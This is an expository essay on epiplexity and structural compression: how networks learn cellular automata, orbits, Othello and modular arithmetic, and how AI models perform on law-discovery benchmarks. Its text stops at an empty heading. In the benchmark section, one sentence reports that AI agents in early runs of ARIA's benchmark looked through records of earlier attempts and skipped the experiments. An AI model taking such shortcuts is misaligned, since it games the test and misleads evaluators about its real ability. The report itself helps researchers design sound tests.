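An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that all change together in steps. A cell's new value depends only on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, so eight bits are enough to specify a rule, and there are 256 possible rules. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* compares three of them:

- Under rule 15, a cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's value.
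- Under rule 30, a cell takes its left neighbour's value, reversed if the cell itself or its right neighbour is 1.
- Under rule 54, a cell changes its value if at least one neighbour is 1, and otherwise keeps it.

The researchers ran each rule for 48 steps on a grid of 64 cells and trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the final row from the starting row. They estimated both quantities for 100 million tokens of final rows.

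| Rule | Epiplexity | Time-bounded entropy | Loss during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Low | Low | Fell quickly, then levelled off |
| 30 | Almost none | As high as possible | Made no progress |
| 54 | High | Medium | Kept falling slowly |

An observer with enough time would find all three rules equally easy, because the eight-bit rule and a loop generate the final row exactly. The networks had to predict that row with much less computation. Rule 15 has an easy shortcut, because the 48 reversals cancel out and the final row is the starting row moved 48 places along. The networks found no usable pattern in rule 30, and some systems may have no shortcut to simulation. Rule 54 produces moving shapes that a network can learn to follow, though not perfectly.

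How random rule 30 looks depends on how much work it takes to predict. When the researchers ran the rule for only four steps on 32 cells, transformers learned to predict the result perfectly. The researchers then hid up to five of the starting cells. With *h* cells hidden, there are 2^*h* possible starting rows, and even the best prediction of the final row leaves *h* bits uncertain. The networks reached this limit each time, but the compute they needed grew exponentially with *h*, as expected if they were testing every possibility. The estimated epiplexity also grew as more cells were hidden.

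The process that generates these rows never infers a hidden cell, so predicting them requires a procedure that the process doesn't contain. The researchers compare this to a murder mystery. The author can choose the murderer first and then write the clues, but the reader has to work backwards from the clues to the murderer.

### The usual trend with more compute

For ordinary data, Finzi and colleagues expect epiplexity to rise and time-bounded entropy to fall as the compute budget grows. They assume that larger networks learn more from each example, and that enlarging the network or the training set brings diminishing returns. Under these assumptions, the best use of a bigger budget is to enlarge both the network and the training set, and a network trained on more data typically learns more structure.

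They put numbers on this using a scaling law, a formula fitted to the losses of many training runs:

L(N, D) = E + (N₀/N)^α + (D₀/D)^β.

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited data, and the other constants depend on the kind of data. With exponents typical of language models and a compute budget that is small for the amount of data, epiplexity grows as T^0.19, and the part of the time-bounded entropy that training can remove shrinks as T^−0.07. Ten times as much compute therefore yields about 55% more structure and removes about 15% of that reducible randomness.

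If the dataset stays the same, the structure eventually levels off at

S_∞ = β/(1 − β) × D₀^β × 𝒟^(1−β),

where 𝒟 is the number of tokens in the dataset. With the constants for language, a trillion tokens of text would give about 90 billion bits of structure, or 11 gigabytes. About 2.7 trillion bits would still look random. Doubling the amount of text would raise the limit on structure by about 64%, while more compute alone would eventually add almost nothing. These figures use the simpler estimate, so the stricter one would probably give less structure.

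Different kinds of data contain very different amounts of epiplexity. When it was measured in five billion tokens each of web text, chess games and small greyscale images, using networks of up to 160 million parameters, the text had the most and the images the least. The images, from CIFAR-5M, had the most information in total, but more than 99% of it was random to the model, which could not predict the exact shades of individual pixels. Qiu and colleagues later also measured more structure in text than in images, and very little in random or simple repeating strings.

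Discarding detail can increase the amount of structure that a network finds. Replacing pixels with codes that represent whole patches significantly raised the estimated epiplexity of a trillion tokens of image data. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* suggests that the codes let the model concentrate on higher-level structure, in which case coarse-graining would be helping structural compression. But each code covers more of an image than a pixel does, so a trillion codes cover more images, which may account for part of the increase.

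The order of the data also matters. The researchers wrote the same chess games in two orders, with the moves either before or after the final board. Working out the board from the moves only requires tracking the pieces, while inferring the moves from the board is much harder. With little compute, the two orders gave similar results. As compute grew, the harder order gave more time-bounded entropy and epiplexity.

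The researchers then trained both kinds of network further on two new tasks. The two kinds did about equally well at chess puzzles, but the networks that had seen the board first were significantly better at judging which side was ahead. The extra structure noticeably helped with only one of the tasks, and the researchers warn that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee success on any particular task.

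### Gliders, and a budget large enough to do without them

Conway's Game of Life is a cellular automaton on a two-dimensional grid. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. Applying this rule to a board of 1,000 by 1,000 cells for 1,000 steps takes a billion cell updates.

An observer who knows the game's patterns can predict parts of the board much faster. A glider is a group of five live cells that moves one cell diagonally every four steps. If nothing is in its way, it will be 250 cells further along after 1,000 steps. A block of four live cells stays where it is, and a line of three alternates between horizontal and vertical. An observer who recognises these objects on the starting board can skip most of the billion updates.

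But the observer then needs a catalogue of the objects, their speeds and the results of their collisions. This is far longer than the exact rule, which takes only 18 bits, one for each combination of a cell's state and its number of live neighbours, from zero to eight. Finzi and colleagues expect the number of patterns worth including to grow with the board. An observer without enough time to run the exact rule needs the catalogue to predict well, while one with enough time can ignore it.

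They base a definition of emergence on this difference. A system is epiplexity-emergent if a slower and a faster observer need about equally long models to predict one step, but the slower observer needs a longer model to predict many steps, and the gap in length grows without limit as the system gets larger. They haven't proved that the Game of Life meets this definition, and a proof is likely to be difficult because small changes to the rule can destroy the patterns.

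They instead tested the idea with rule 54, which also produces gliders, this time over 64 steps. Some networks predicted the final row directly. Others, which the researchers call looped, wrote out an intermediate row every four steps, using each to predict the next. The extra rows counted towards both the compute and the length of the description.

Shorter jumps make each prediction much simpler. After 64 steps, a cell's value can depend on every cell in the starting row, but after four steps it depends on only nine cells, which can form 512 patterns.

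At first, more compute had the usual effect of gradually lowering the total description length and raising the epiplexity. The best networks at these budgets predicted the final row directly. Looped networks did worse, probably because they didn't yet have enough compute to work through all the intermediate rows. Above a certain budget, a looped network gave the shortest total description length, and both that total and the epiplexity dropped abruptly. The researchers' explanation is that the direct networks had been learning more and more about gliders and their collisions, while the looped network could apply the short rule repeatedly.

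Networks that wrote out fewer intermediate rows did no better than networks that predicted the outcome directly. With eight jumps instead of sixteen, each new cell depends on 17 earlier ones, which can form 131,072 patterns. The researchers suggest that writing out the extra rows then added more work than it saved.

The evidence for this explanation is indirect because it comes from description lengths, not from examining what the networks computed. The experiment shows that a short, slow rule can become the best choice once an observer has enough computing time to run it. Because the researchers supplied the intermediate rows during training, it does not show that a network would learn to work step by step without them.

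Finzi and colleagues think such a drop is uncommon. In principle, an observer could replace everything it knows about animals, weather and cities with the basic laws of physics and a simulation of the world, but the computation would be too large for any physical observer to carry out. They therefore expect more compute to keep revealing more structure in natural data at realistic budgets.

Noguer i Alonso argues more generally that the length of the best model can rise and then fall as computing time increases. In the argument, a short rule generates data with recognisable local patterns, but recovering the rule takes a lot of computation. An observer with little computing time finds nothing, one with more stores a library of patterns, and one with enough to recover the rule replaces the library with it. A secure pseudorandom generator wouldn't work as an example, because any library that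 helped to predict its output could also be used to distinguish that output from coin tosses. The paper suggests that financial models might similarly develop from a collection of market regularities into a compact model of the market's underlying state, but it doesn't test this on market data.

### More rules, or more general ones

Higher epiplexity means that the best model is longer but not necessarily more unified, and the examples of falling bodies show why.

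| Change | Length of the model | Total length |
|---|---|---|
| Adding air resistance to the rule for one ball | 50 bits longer | Shorter, given enough readings |
| Replacing fifty separate rules with one shared rule | 10,780 bits shorter | 10,780 bits shorter |
| Moving instrument noise into the model | Longer | No shorter |

The first two changes both improve the structural compression of the data, but one lengthens the model and the other shortens it. "More structural compression" can therefore mean either more rules or fewer, more general ones. Telling these apart requires knowing the total length and how many cases each rule covers, as well as the length of the model.

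In an experiment in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, a network learned more structure when it needed an additional rule. Each sequence in the data used eight symbols, and a random table gave the chance of each symbol following any other. The network saw the table before the sequence, but with the entries for some symbols hidden. It could look up the visible entries but had to estimate the hidden ones from the sequence so far. One of these procedures was enough when none or all of the entries were hidden. When only some were hidden, the network needed both, and its epiplexity was higher than in either of those cases.

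Limited running time can also make a model longer. The blog post *From Entropy to Epiplexity (Interestingness Part 2)* gives an example from mathematics. A short program can search all possible texts and list every theorem that the proof-checking language Lean accepts, but this would take far too long to be practical. A program with a realistic time limit would do better to store the parts of mathematics that come up most often, which makes it longer.

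Similarly, a short program could play chess perfectly by examining every possible continuation, but the time this takes grows exponentially with the size of the board. The rules of chess take only a few hundred bytes, but the networks of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, have tens of millions of parameters.

These cases count against the idea that compact laws are mainly a workaround for limited resources, because the observer with the least running time needs the catalogue of gliders or the library of theorems, while the one with the most can use the short rule. The usual trend towards longer models doesn't support the idea either, because a model may grow by treating more cases individually or by including more regularities that each cover many cases.

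Other measures of structure may behave differently. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes the length of a model from the amount of information a learner's internal state carries about its environment, and notes that a more capable learner can encode more of this information. If structure is measured by this information, replacing a catalogue with a much shorter but equally informative law need not count as a loss of structure.

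Replacing many rules with one doesn't always require more running time, either. The looped network could use the short rule only because it had time for the extra steps, but one formula for fifty falling bodies runs just as fast as fifty separate formulas, and the difficulty is finding it. Epiplexity leaves out that difficulty because its definition starts from the best program within the time limit, whether or not anyone has found it. *A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (2026) similarly distinguishes the structure available to an observer from the process of acquiring it. A learner with a fixed limit on running time may therefore still move from many rules to one if it has longer to search.

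## Whether models that predict well have found the law

Description lengths can indicate how much a network has learned, but not what. To find that out, researchers can train a network on data that follow a known law and then look for that law inside the network. Planetary orbits suit this test because both Kepler's ellipses and Newton's more general law of gravitation describe them.

### A network trained on ten million solar systems

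In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict orbits. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a sun and one to ten planets, which gave 20 billion tokens of training data. Each token was one coordinate of a sun or planet, rounded to one of 7,000 bins about two million kilometres wide, and the transformer received no masses, velocities or forces.

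The model predicted the motion of planets in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999. R² is the share of the variation in a quantity that a prediction accounts for, so 1 is perfect. The model's squared error when predicting one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the squared error from assuming that the planet had not moved.

Predictions this good could come from a general law or from many narrower patterns. To tell which, Vafa and colleagues developed the inductive bias probe. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to generalise from limited data in some ways rather than others. The probe trains a network on small new tasks and examines how it generalises. A network that organises orbits by mass, position and velocity should easily learn new quantities that depend on them.

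One of their simpler examples shows the procedure. A walker starts at position 1 on a line of five positions and at each step goes left, goes right or stays put. The network sees only the list of moves. "Right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both end at position 2. The probe then works as follows:

1. Give each position a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Train the network further on 100 examples, each a list of moves with the label of its final position.
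3. Record the labels that the network predicts for other lists.
4. Repeat with new random labels, 100 times in all.

If the network keeps track of the position, it will always give the same label to two lists that end in the same place, and it will give different labels about half the time to two lists that end in different places. The first score falls if the network separates lists that end in the same place, and the second falls if it merges lists that end in different places. Both run from 0 (uninformative) to 1 (perfect). A transformer trained to predict the walker's moves scored 0.48 and 0.68, although the move it ranked first was always legal. An LSTM, an older kind of network that carries a running summary from step to step, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

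For orbits, the researchers replaced the labels with numbers calculated from the masses, relative positions and velocities. The transformer generalised poorly. It often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

### Five wrong formulas for gravity

Vafa and colleagues also tested the network on force itself. Newton's law gives the force between a sun and a planet as

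F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, *r* is the distance between them and G is a constant. The researchers trained the network further on the true forces at 1% of the points along the orbits of our own solar system. Its predictions for the remaining points were poor.

They then trained it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems and used symbolic regression to find a formula for its predictions. Their program, PySR, evolves formulas by repeatedly changing and combining them and keeping those that fit well for their length. Given five samples of the network's predictions, it returned five different formulas, all wrong. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and three of the five left out distance.

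As a check, the researchers gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a simple method that predicts forces by averaging those in the two most similar known cases. Symbolic regression recovered Newton's law from these predictions in all five samples, so the procedure can find the law when the predictions follow it.

This comparison favours the simple method, which was given the masses, whereas the transformer had to infer them. It is almost impossible to infer the mass of a planet far lighter than its sun from its orbit, because light and heavy planets accelerate almost equally. But this cannot explain the whole failure. In the test on our own solar system, the researchers rescaled the forces along each orbit, so the planet's mass made no difference. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, which can be inferred from the motion of both bodies, and again got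 a wrong formula, F ∝ m₁/e^*r*.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. By their description, all five samples came from a single fine-tuned network. The formulas are weaker evidence for the conclusion than they appear, because symbolic regression may return a different poor formula for each sample if no short formula fits the network's predictions well. The experiment therefore shows that the predictions don't follow a compact law of force, but not that the network contains five laws.

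### Othello boards that allow the same moves

The same researchers trained five kinds of network on 20 million games of Othello, a board game in which players take turns placing tiles and turning over their opponent's. The networks saw only the sequence of moves, not the board. The moves they predicted were legal more than 99% of the time, but they did poorly on the inductive bias probe.

Many different Othello boards allow exactly the same next moves, and the networks tended to treat such boards as the same. The transformer scored 0.63 at telling boards apart when they allowed different moves, but only 0.46 when they allowed the same ones. A simple recurrent network scored 0.80 and 0.52. The gap was statistically significant for all five kinds of network. When the researchers trained a network to reconstruct the board, it often produced an incorrect board that allowed exactly the same moves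 as the real one.

This is coarse-graining fitted to the training task. A network that only has to name a legal move needs no information about the board beyond which moves are legal. The set of legal moves is close to the minimal sufficient statistic for that task, but it isn't enough to predict the rest of the game, because two boards with the same legal moves now may allow different ones later. A transformer can make up for the missing information by processing the whole list of moves again at every turn.

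The merging was only partial, and the networks had learned a good deal about the board. On a new task, judging whether black or white had more tiles, a transformer trained on Othello reached 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for one that started from random settings. Yet the untrained transformer had scored slightly higher on the probe for treating identical boards alike, and much higher for telling different boards apart. Among the trained networks, those with better probe scores usually did better on new tasks, but there were only five of them, and the correlations ranged from 0.46 to 0.97. The probe therefore measures one aspect of what a network has learned and can miss knowledge useful for other tasks.

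### Coarser bins and a better map

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of the failure on orbits, starting with the 7,000 bins. A transformer represents each bin by a list of numbers, called an embedding, which is random at the start of training. The embeddings of two neighbouring bins are then no more alike than those of two bins at opposite ends of the solar system, so the network has to learn from the data which bins are close together.

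Vafa and colleagues' network had learned the bins' positions only roughly. Liu and colleagues tried to read off each position with a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the numbers inside a network. The best probe had an R² of 0.86. When they used the network's embeddings to redraw a circular orbit, the orbit broke up into four blurred clumps. Without a good map of positions, a network can't reliably calculate distances, which determine the force.

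Using fewer, coarser bins improved the map. In small experiments on back-and-forth motion along a line, Liu and colleagues found that

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15,

where *V* is the number of bins and *D* is the number of training tokens. By this formula, halving the number of bins removes about 60% of the error in the map, while doubling the data removes about 55%. The main reason is that each bin turns up more often in the data when there are fewer of them. Making the embeddings longer helped very little beyond a length of eight numbers. At the scale of the original experiment, cutting the number of bins from 7,000 to 128 improved the map dramatically.

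Very coarse bins also make predictions coarse, so an intermediate number of bins gave the most accurate predictions, and that number rose with the amount of training data. This agrees with the resolution reading of the compute claim, except that the scarce resource was data. Peng and colleagues similarly found that networks trained on few labelled images of clothing did better with coarser categories. Here, though, discarding detail also helped a network represent space, and it would need that representation to find a law.

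### Two positions or a hundred

Liu and colleagues then dropped the bins and gave networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers. At first this made long predictions unstable. The network uses each predicted position to calculate the next, so small errors grew until the planet fell into the sun or flew away. Adding a little random noise to the earlier positions during training taught the network to correct such errors. With this change, networks using coordinates predicted better than those using bins for every amount of data tested.

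But predicting well still didn't lead them to Newton's law. What made the difference was context length, here the number of past positions the network could use. Newton's law needs only two. Over a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + (Δt)² × acceleration,

and the acceleration depends only on where the planet is now. Earlier positions would add nothing if the data were exact.

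The researchers trained networks with different context lengths. They used linear probes to look for the strength and direction of the force, and for quantities describing the ellipse, including its length, width and orientation.

| Positions available | R² for force | R² for the ellipse | Predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | About 0.999 | About 0.9 | Less accurate |
| 100 | About 0.9 | About 0.998 | More accurate |

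The network given two past positions encoded the force almost perfectly, while the one given a hundred encoded the ellipse instead. Liu and colleagues infer that the second network fits a curve to the past positions and continues it. They think it predicts better because a fit to a hundred positions is less sensitive to noise than a calculation from two.

So the network with the shorter context came closer to the more general law, even though a longer context gave better predictions. This counts against a simple rule that more capacity leads to more general laws. The short context helped because it removed an alternative to working out forces. A network with a hundred positions can predict well by continuing the curve, so it doesn't need to work out forces.

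The result depends partly on the simplification that every sun in Liu and colleagues' data had the same mass. In the earlier study, the masses ranged from half to five times that of our own sun. Two positions are enough to calculate a planet's velocity, but not how strongly its sun pulls on it. If the sun's mass varied, the network would need at least a third position to work out the acceleration. The network with two positions therefore encoded the pull of a sun of one fixed mass. Newton's law also describes how the pull changes with mass, which the network could not have learned from these data.

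### An ellipse is also a short rule

Both papers treat Newton's law as the deeper account and the ellipse as curve fitting. But an ellipse is itself an excellent structural compression, as the twelve numbers for Mars showed. The orbits in these experiments also give a learner very little reason to look beyond it.

Vafa and colleagues left out the forces between planets, which are weak because planets are much lighter than suns. They generated each orbit by solving Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's position on its ellipse at any time. A network that inferred the ellipse and then solved the same equation would have found the program that produced the data.

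Description length hardly favours Newton here either. For a system of *K* planets moving in a plane, the two rules need the following constants:

| Rule | For each planet | For the sun | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kepler's | Size, elongation, direction and starting place of the ellipse | Mass, which sets the pace of every orbit | 4*K* + 1 |
| Newton's | Two coordinates and two components of velocity | Mass | 4*K* + 1 |

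The totals are the same, and Kepler's rule can give a position centuries ahead without calculating the steps in between. If the simulations included the planets' pull on one another, fixed ellipses would leave a residual like the one for Saturn. Newton's law would remove it but require one more number per planet, its mass. Adding falling objects or tides would favour Newton's law further, because it unifies them with planetary motion.

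A network that had represented the ellipses well should still have passed the force test, because it would encode the planet's distance from the sun, and within a single orbit the force is a constant divided by the square of that distance. The network more likely failed because it represented positions poorly than because it had learned Kepler's ellipses instead of a force law.

Linear probes can show that a network represents a quantity in an easily readable form, but not that the network uses it. In Liu and colleagues' data, a planet's position and velocity determine both the force and the ellipse, so either network could have derived both. The probes measured which one each network represented more directly. A stronger test would be to change the encoded force inside the network and see whether the predicted position changes as Newton's law requires. Liu and colleagues also note that someone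 has to know what to look for before using a probe, so probing can only confirm laws that are already known.

They speculate that a network using Newton's law would predict better in situations unlike its training data. That would be the best reason to prefer such a network, and one could test the idea with a planet that orbits two suns, since no ellipse fits its path.

### Language models that search for laws

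These networks were small, learned only from coordinates and had no way to write down a hypothesis and test it. Vafa and colleagues compared them with three language models available in 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, without being told that the numbers were forces. Multiplying each force by the squared distance from the sun gives the same number every time, so the ten known forces are enough to calculate the rest. All three models mostly did badly, and symbolic regression on their answers produced wrong laws. But the test covered only five solar systems, and newer AI systems can run experiments and use fitting software.

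Older methods for finding laws relied heavily on what people built into them. One well-known method, SINDy, selects terms for an equation from a list the user supplies. Vafa and colleagues point to a 2023 study by Lemos and colleagues that recovered Newton's law of gravitation from a neural network trained on orbits. That network had Newton's laws of motion built into its design, so it only had to find the force.

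Recent benchmarks try to measure how much a system can find without such help. LLM-SRBench rewrites familiar equations and adds invented ones, so that language models can't simply recall the answers. *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (2026) tested several methods on 128 of its problems from physics, biology, chemistry and materials science. The methods recovered the exact formula in fewer than 10% of cases.

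In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave fourteen language models 118 problems they had built from published research. In one setting, the models had real data and tried to beat the best published formula. In the other, the researchers added new terms to a published formula and hid the result in a simulator that the models could query. Recovering only the published part scored 50%, and recovering the complete hidden law scored 100%.

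OpenAI's GPT-6 scored highest at finding hidden laws, averaging 72.5%, up from 58.3% for GPT-5.5. GPT-6 averaged 51.3% on the real data, where matching the best published formula scores 50%. Successive models differ in much more than compute, so we can't attribute the improvement to compute alone.

Huang and colleagues also checked whether each formula made scientific sense. One model's best-fitting formula for a problem in nuclear physics contained a resonance peak that doesn't exist. When two models had different accuracy on the same problem, the more accurate formula was also the more valid one 53.6% of the time (counting ties as half), barely better than chance. The models also had trouble selecting their best formulas. Weaker models tried formulas as good as those of the leading models but submitted worse ones.

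Nearly half of the problems required a single form of law for several groups, with different constants for each. In one, the models received data on how 11 crystals bend light and had to find a formula that would also work for three others. This is close to the problem of the fifty falling bodies. GPT-6 did about as well at finding hidden laws of this kind (74.5%) as laws for a single group (70.8%).

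### Good predictions from the wrong equations

*Unsatz* (Ji, Wang and Sun, November 2026) introduces a harder test. Physicists use "ansatz" for the trial form of a model before anyone has fitted its constants. Most benchmarks supply much of this form, but in *Unsatz* an AI agent has to work out which variables exist, which are hidden and how they interact.

Each of its 80 simulated systems comes from a randomly generated program. The agent chooses experiments within a limited budget and writes a program to explain the results, and separate software fits the constants. The score depends on predictions for conditions the agent never saw, including more extreme starting points, new interventions and much longer runs. For systems without randomness, the typical error must be less than a tenth of the system's variation, even on the hardest group of tests.

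OpenAI's GPT 6 Astra solved 48 systems and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38. The other seven language models solved between 17 and 24. Ji and colleagues ran nine other methods, including symbolic regression and neural networks, on the systems without randomness.

| Kind of system | Number | GPT 6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Nine other methods together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes over time, no randomness | 48 | 30 | 22 | 4 |
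| Fixed relations between variables | 16 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| Random behaviour | 16 | 9 | 7 | Not tested |

The language models' advantage came entirely from systems that change over time, where hidden variables and feedback matter most. Finding the variables was often easier than finding the equations. In a network of twelve connected nodes, both GPT 6 Astra and a DeepSeek model identified all sixteen connections, but only GPT 6 Astra found equations that predicted well. In 55% of the failed attempts, the agent had bought enough data for the true program to pass the tests once the software had fitted the program's constants to that data.

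Closer fits could also be misleading. In a simulated ecosystem, DeepSeek's model revised its program and reduced the error on its own experiments by 76%. Its error on the hidden tests rose from 0.29 to 126. The new equation for one population, at the lowest rate of feeding, was

rate of change = −0.427*b* + 0.441*b*²,

where *b* is the size of the population. Below about 0.97 the population shrinks, and above that it grows without limit. None of the agent's experiments at that feeding rate had gone above 0.97, so the data gave no warning.

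A program could pass the hidden tests without matching the original law. Of the 230 programs that passed, 224 had different terms from the true law, and 25 had a different number of hidden variables. Some of these may be the same law in another form, but others are only good approximations. GPT 6 Astra solved one ecosystem with an error of 0.091, just inside the limit, although its program mismatched the populations and the resources they used up.

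Reusing a finding elsewhere is better evidence that an agent has found something general. Ji and colleagues built pairs of systems that shared one mechanism but had different equations around it. Agents that started with a correct program for the first system solved the second in 15 of 42 attempts, compared with 5 of 64 for agents without one. When the second system lacked the shared mechanism, a correct program made no significant difference (2 of 42 and 1 of 64). The orbit network failed to show this kind of reuse when it moved from positions to forces. The agents' reuse still depended on the researchers choosing which system to offer next.

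Tests like these work only if the agent has to discover the rules. ARIA (2026), a British research funding agency, found that agents in early runs of its benchmark sometimes looked through records of previous attempts instead of experimenting.

Language models have also found compact formulas in real research. In a February 2026 roundup, Anthropic describes a theoretical physics result in which a model reduced complicated expressions to a short general formula. Physicists then used the same approach for calculations about gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity. People had chosen the problem and already had the expressions, so the model's contribution was to compress them.

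### General relativity from the knowledge of 1911

In February 2026, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a test in which people would supply much less. According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, he would train an AI system only on knowledge up to 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He would regard success as a sign of artificial general intelligence.

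Several people have since built "vintage" language models from old texts. Zhang (2026) describes one by Michael Hla, an independent researcher, in *Can AI Achieve an “Einstein-Style” Scientific Breakthrough?*, an article in the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*. Hla trained it on texts from before 1900 and gave it observations that had led to quantum mechanics and relativity, along with Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a lift. When asked to explain how light knocks electrons out of metal, the model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. Most of its answers failed, and it often only imitated the language of old physics.

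This is weak evidence of what a larger system could do. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, the description of one version of Hla's model, lists 3.3 billion parameters, which is small for a language model. Hla had also rewarded it for reasoning about physics and supplied some of the crucial clues, so even a success would not have fully met Hassabis's conditions.

A larger model, talkie, came out in April 2026, and Digital Humanities Now's *Editors’ Choice* (2026) called it the largest of its kind to date. According to talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, it has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. Its makers also trained a modern model with the same design and amount of compute, so that the effect of old data can be separated from the effect of size. In a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, their report lists Hassabis's question among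 the research aims for such models. Talkie can't be used for that test because general relativity was already in textbooks by 1931.

Zhang reports that the model could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s, because old documents may have wrong dates and digital copies may contain later material. A model with a 1911 cutoff would need much cleaner data, since a single passage about curved spacetime could reveal the answer.

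Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues in *LLMs can’t jump* (2026) that scientific discovery is not a search for the shortest program that explains the observations. He reasons that Einstein had very few observations that called for a new theory of gravity, so compressing data could not have led him to it. Zahavy accepts that a language model could derive the consequences of Einstein's assumptions, but claims that it is structurally incapable of making the leap to the assumptions themselves.

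The point about scarce data is a good one, since the planetary tables of 1911 fitted Newton's law so well that a new theory could save only a few bits, far fewer than it would take to write down. But a theory may also have to account for other theories. Newton's gravity acts instantly at any distance, which conflicts with special relativity, published in 1905. General relativity removed the conflict. A learner looking for the shortest consistent account of all of physics would therefore have had a reason to search for a new theory, even without new measurements. This doesn't show that a language model could complete the search, but it weakens the argument that compression could not have guided it.

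Sendhil Mullainathan, one of Vafa's co-authors, takes a less absolute view. In May 2026, an AI system disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Zhang reports that Mullainathan considers this real conceptual progress because the system, though it built on ideas already in the literature, introduced some new, small abstractions instead of relying on brute force. Mullainathan wants researchers to judge AI scientists by how simple their theories are and how much those theories explain, as well as by how accurately they predict.

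## Whether larger neural networks learn finer categories or more general rules

A larger network can use its extra parameters in at least three ways. A network that sorts photographs of animals by species might learn finer categories, such as breeds of dog. It might learn a rule that applies across species, such as how dusk changes any animal's appearance. Or it might memorise the labels of individual photographs. Each of these can lower the error on the training photographs, so researchers need other measurements to distinguish them.

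| Use of the extra parameters | What a researcher would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Finer categories | The network's internal states fall into more groups, using the same counting method at every size |
| Shared rules | The network copes with new combinations, such as a dusk photograph of a species it has seen only by day, and changing one part of it affects all species together |
| Memorised answers | The network does well on the training photographs and badly on new ones, and its description length grows in step with the number of photographs |

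Small networks that learn arithmetic can do two of these in turn, memorising answers at first and finding a rule much later.

### From memorised answers to a rule

On a 12-hour clock, five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock. Mathematicians call this addition modulo 12, and it works for a clock with any number of hours. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on some of the answers in the table for an operation like this and tested them on the rest. Some networks did no better than chance on the unseen questions long after they had fitted the training questions, and then improved to perfect accuracy. The researchers called this delayed improvement grokking. Networks with smaller training sets needed more training to improve.

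*Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026) shows a typical run in which a transformer learned division modulo 97. (On a 97-hour clock, 1 divided by 2 is 49, because twice 49 is 98, one hour past a full circle.) Within 1,000 training steps, the network answered at least 99% of the training questions correctly. Its accuracy on questions left out of training stayed near zero for tens of thousands of steps and reached 99% only after about 79,000.

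The number of parameters and the training data stayed the same throughout this run. The network needed more training compute to move from memorised answers to a rule.

### Addition by rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how such a network adds. It turns each number into a rotation around a circle. For a clock with 113 hours, *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) sets out the method in steps like these:

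1. Choose a whole number *k*, called the frequency, and let ω = 2π*k*/113. Represent the first number, *a*, by cos(ω*a*) and sin(ω*a*), and do the same for the second number, *b*.
2. Combine the two rotations using the identities cos(ω(a+b)) = cos(ωa)cos(ωb) − sin(ωa)sin(ωb) and sin(ω(a+b)) = sin(ωa)cos(ωb) + cos(ωa)sin(ωb).
3. Give each possible answer *c* the score cos(ω(a+b−c)), which is highest when *c* is correct.

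With *k* = 1, each hour is a turn of about 3.19 degrees. Adding 100 and 50 gives turns of 318.6 and 159.3 degrees, for a total of 477.9. This is one full circle plus 117.9 degrees, or 37 hours, which matches 150 − 113. A full turn ends where it started, so the network doesn't need to subtract 113.

With *k* = 1, the correct answer scores 1 and an answer that is off by one scores 0.998, so this frequency barely separates them. With *k* = 45, the same wrong answer scores −0.80. Adding the scores from several frequencies therefore makes the correct answer stand out. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that Nanda and colleagues found three to eight frequencies.

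This is a clear case of structural compression. The table has 12,769 sums. If training covers 30% of them, storing those answers at 7 bits each takes about 27,000 bits and doesn't help with the other sums. Describing the whole table with five frequencies takes about 30 bits, plus a fixed amount for the formulas.

Nanda and colleagues divide the training into three phases: memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup. During circuit formation, the parts that carry out the rotations grow steadily, but test accuracy hardly improves. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains that noise from the memorised answers drowns out the general method. During cleanup, weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step, removes the memorised answers. It works against them because they need a more complex arrangement of parameters than the general method does.

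The jump in accuracy is thus more sudden than the change inside the network. Sheppard and colleagues could see faint, partial versions of the regular patterns well before their network generalised. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that measures with a threshold can make gradual progress look like a jump. Weight decay can't be the whole explanation, because other researchers have observed grokking without it.

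The rotation method also appears outside transformers. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found that an image-generating network, given the numbers as pictures, used the same trigonometric identities.

### How the network's description length changes

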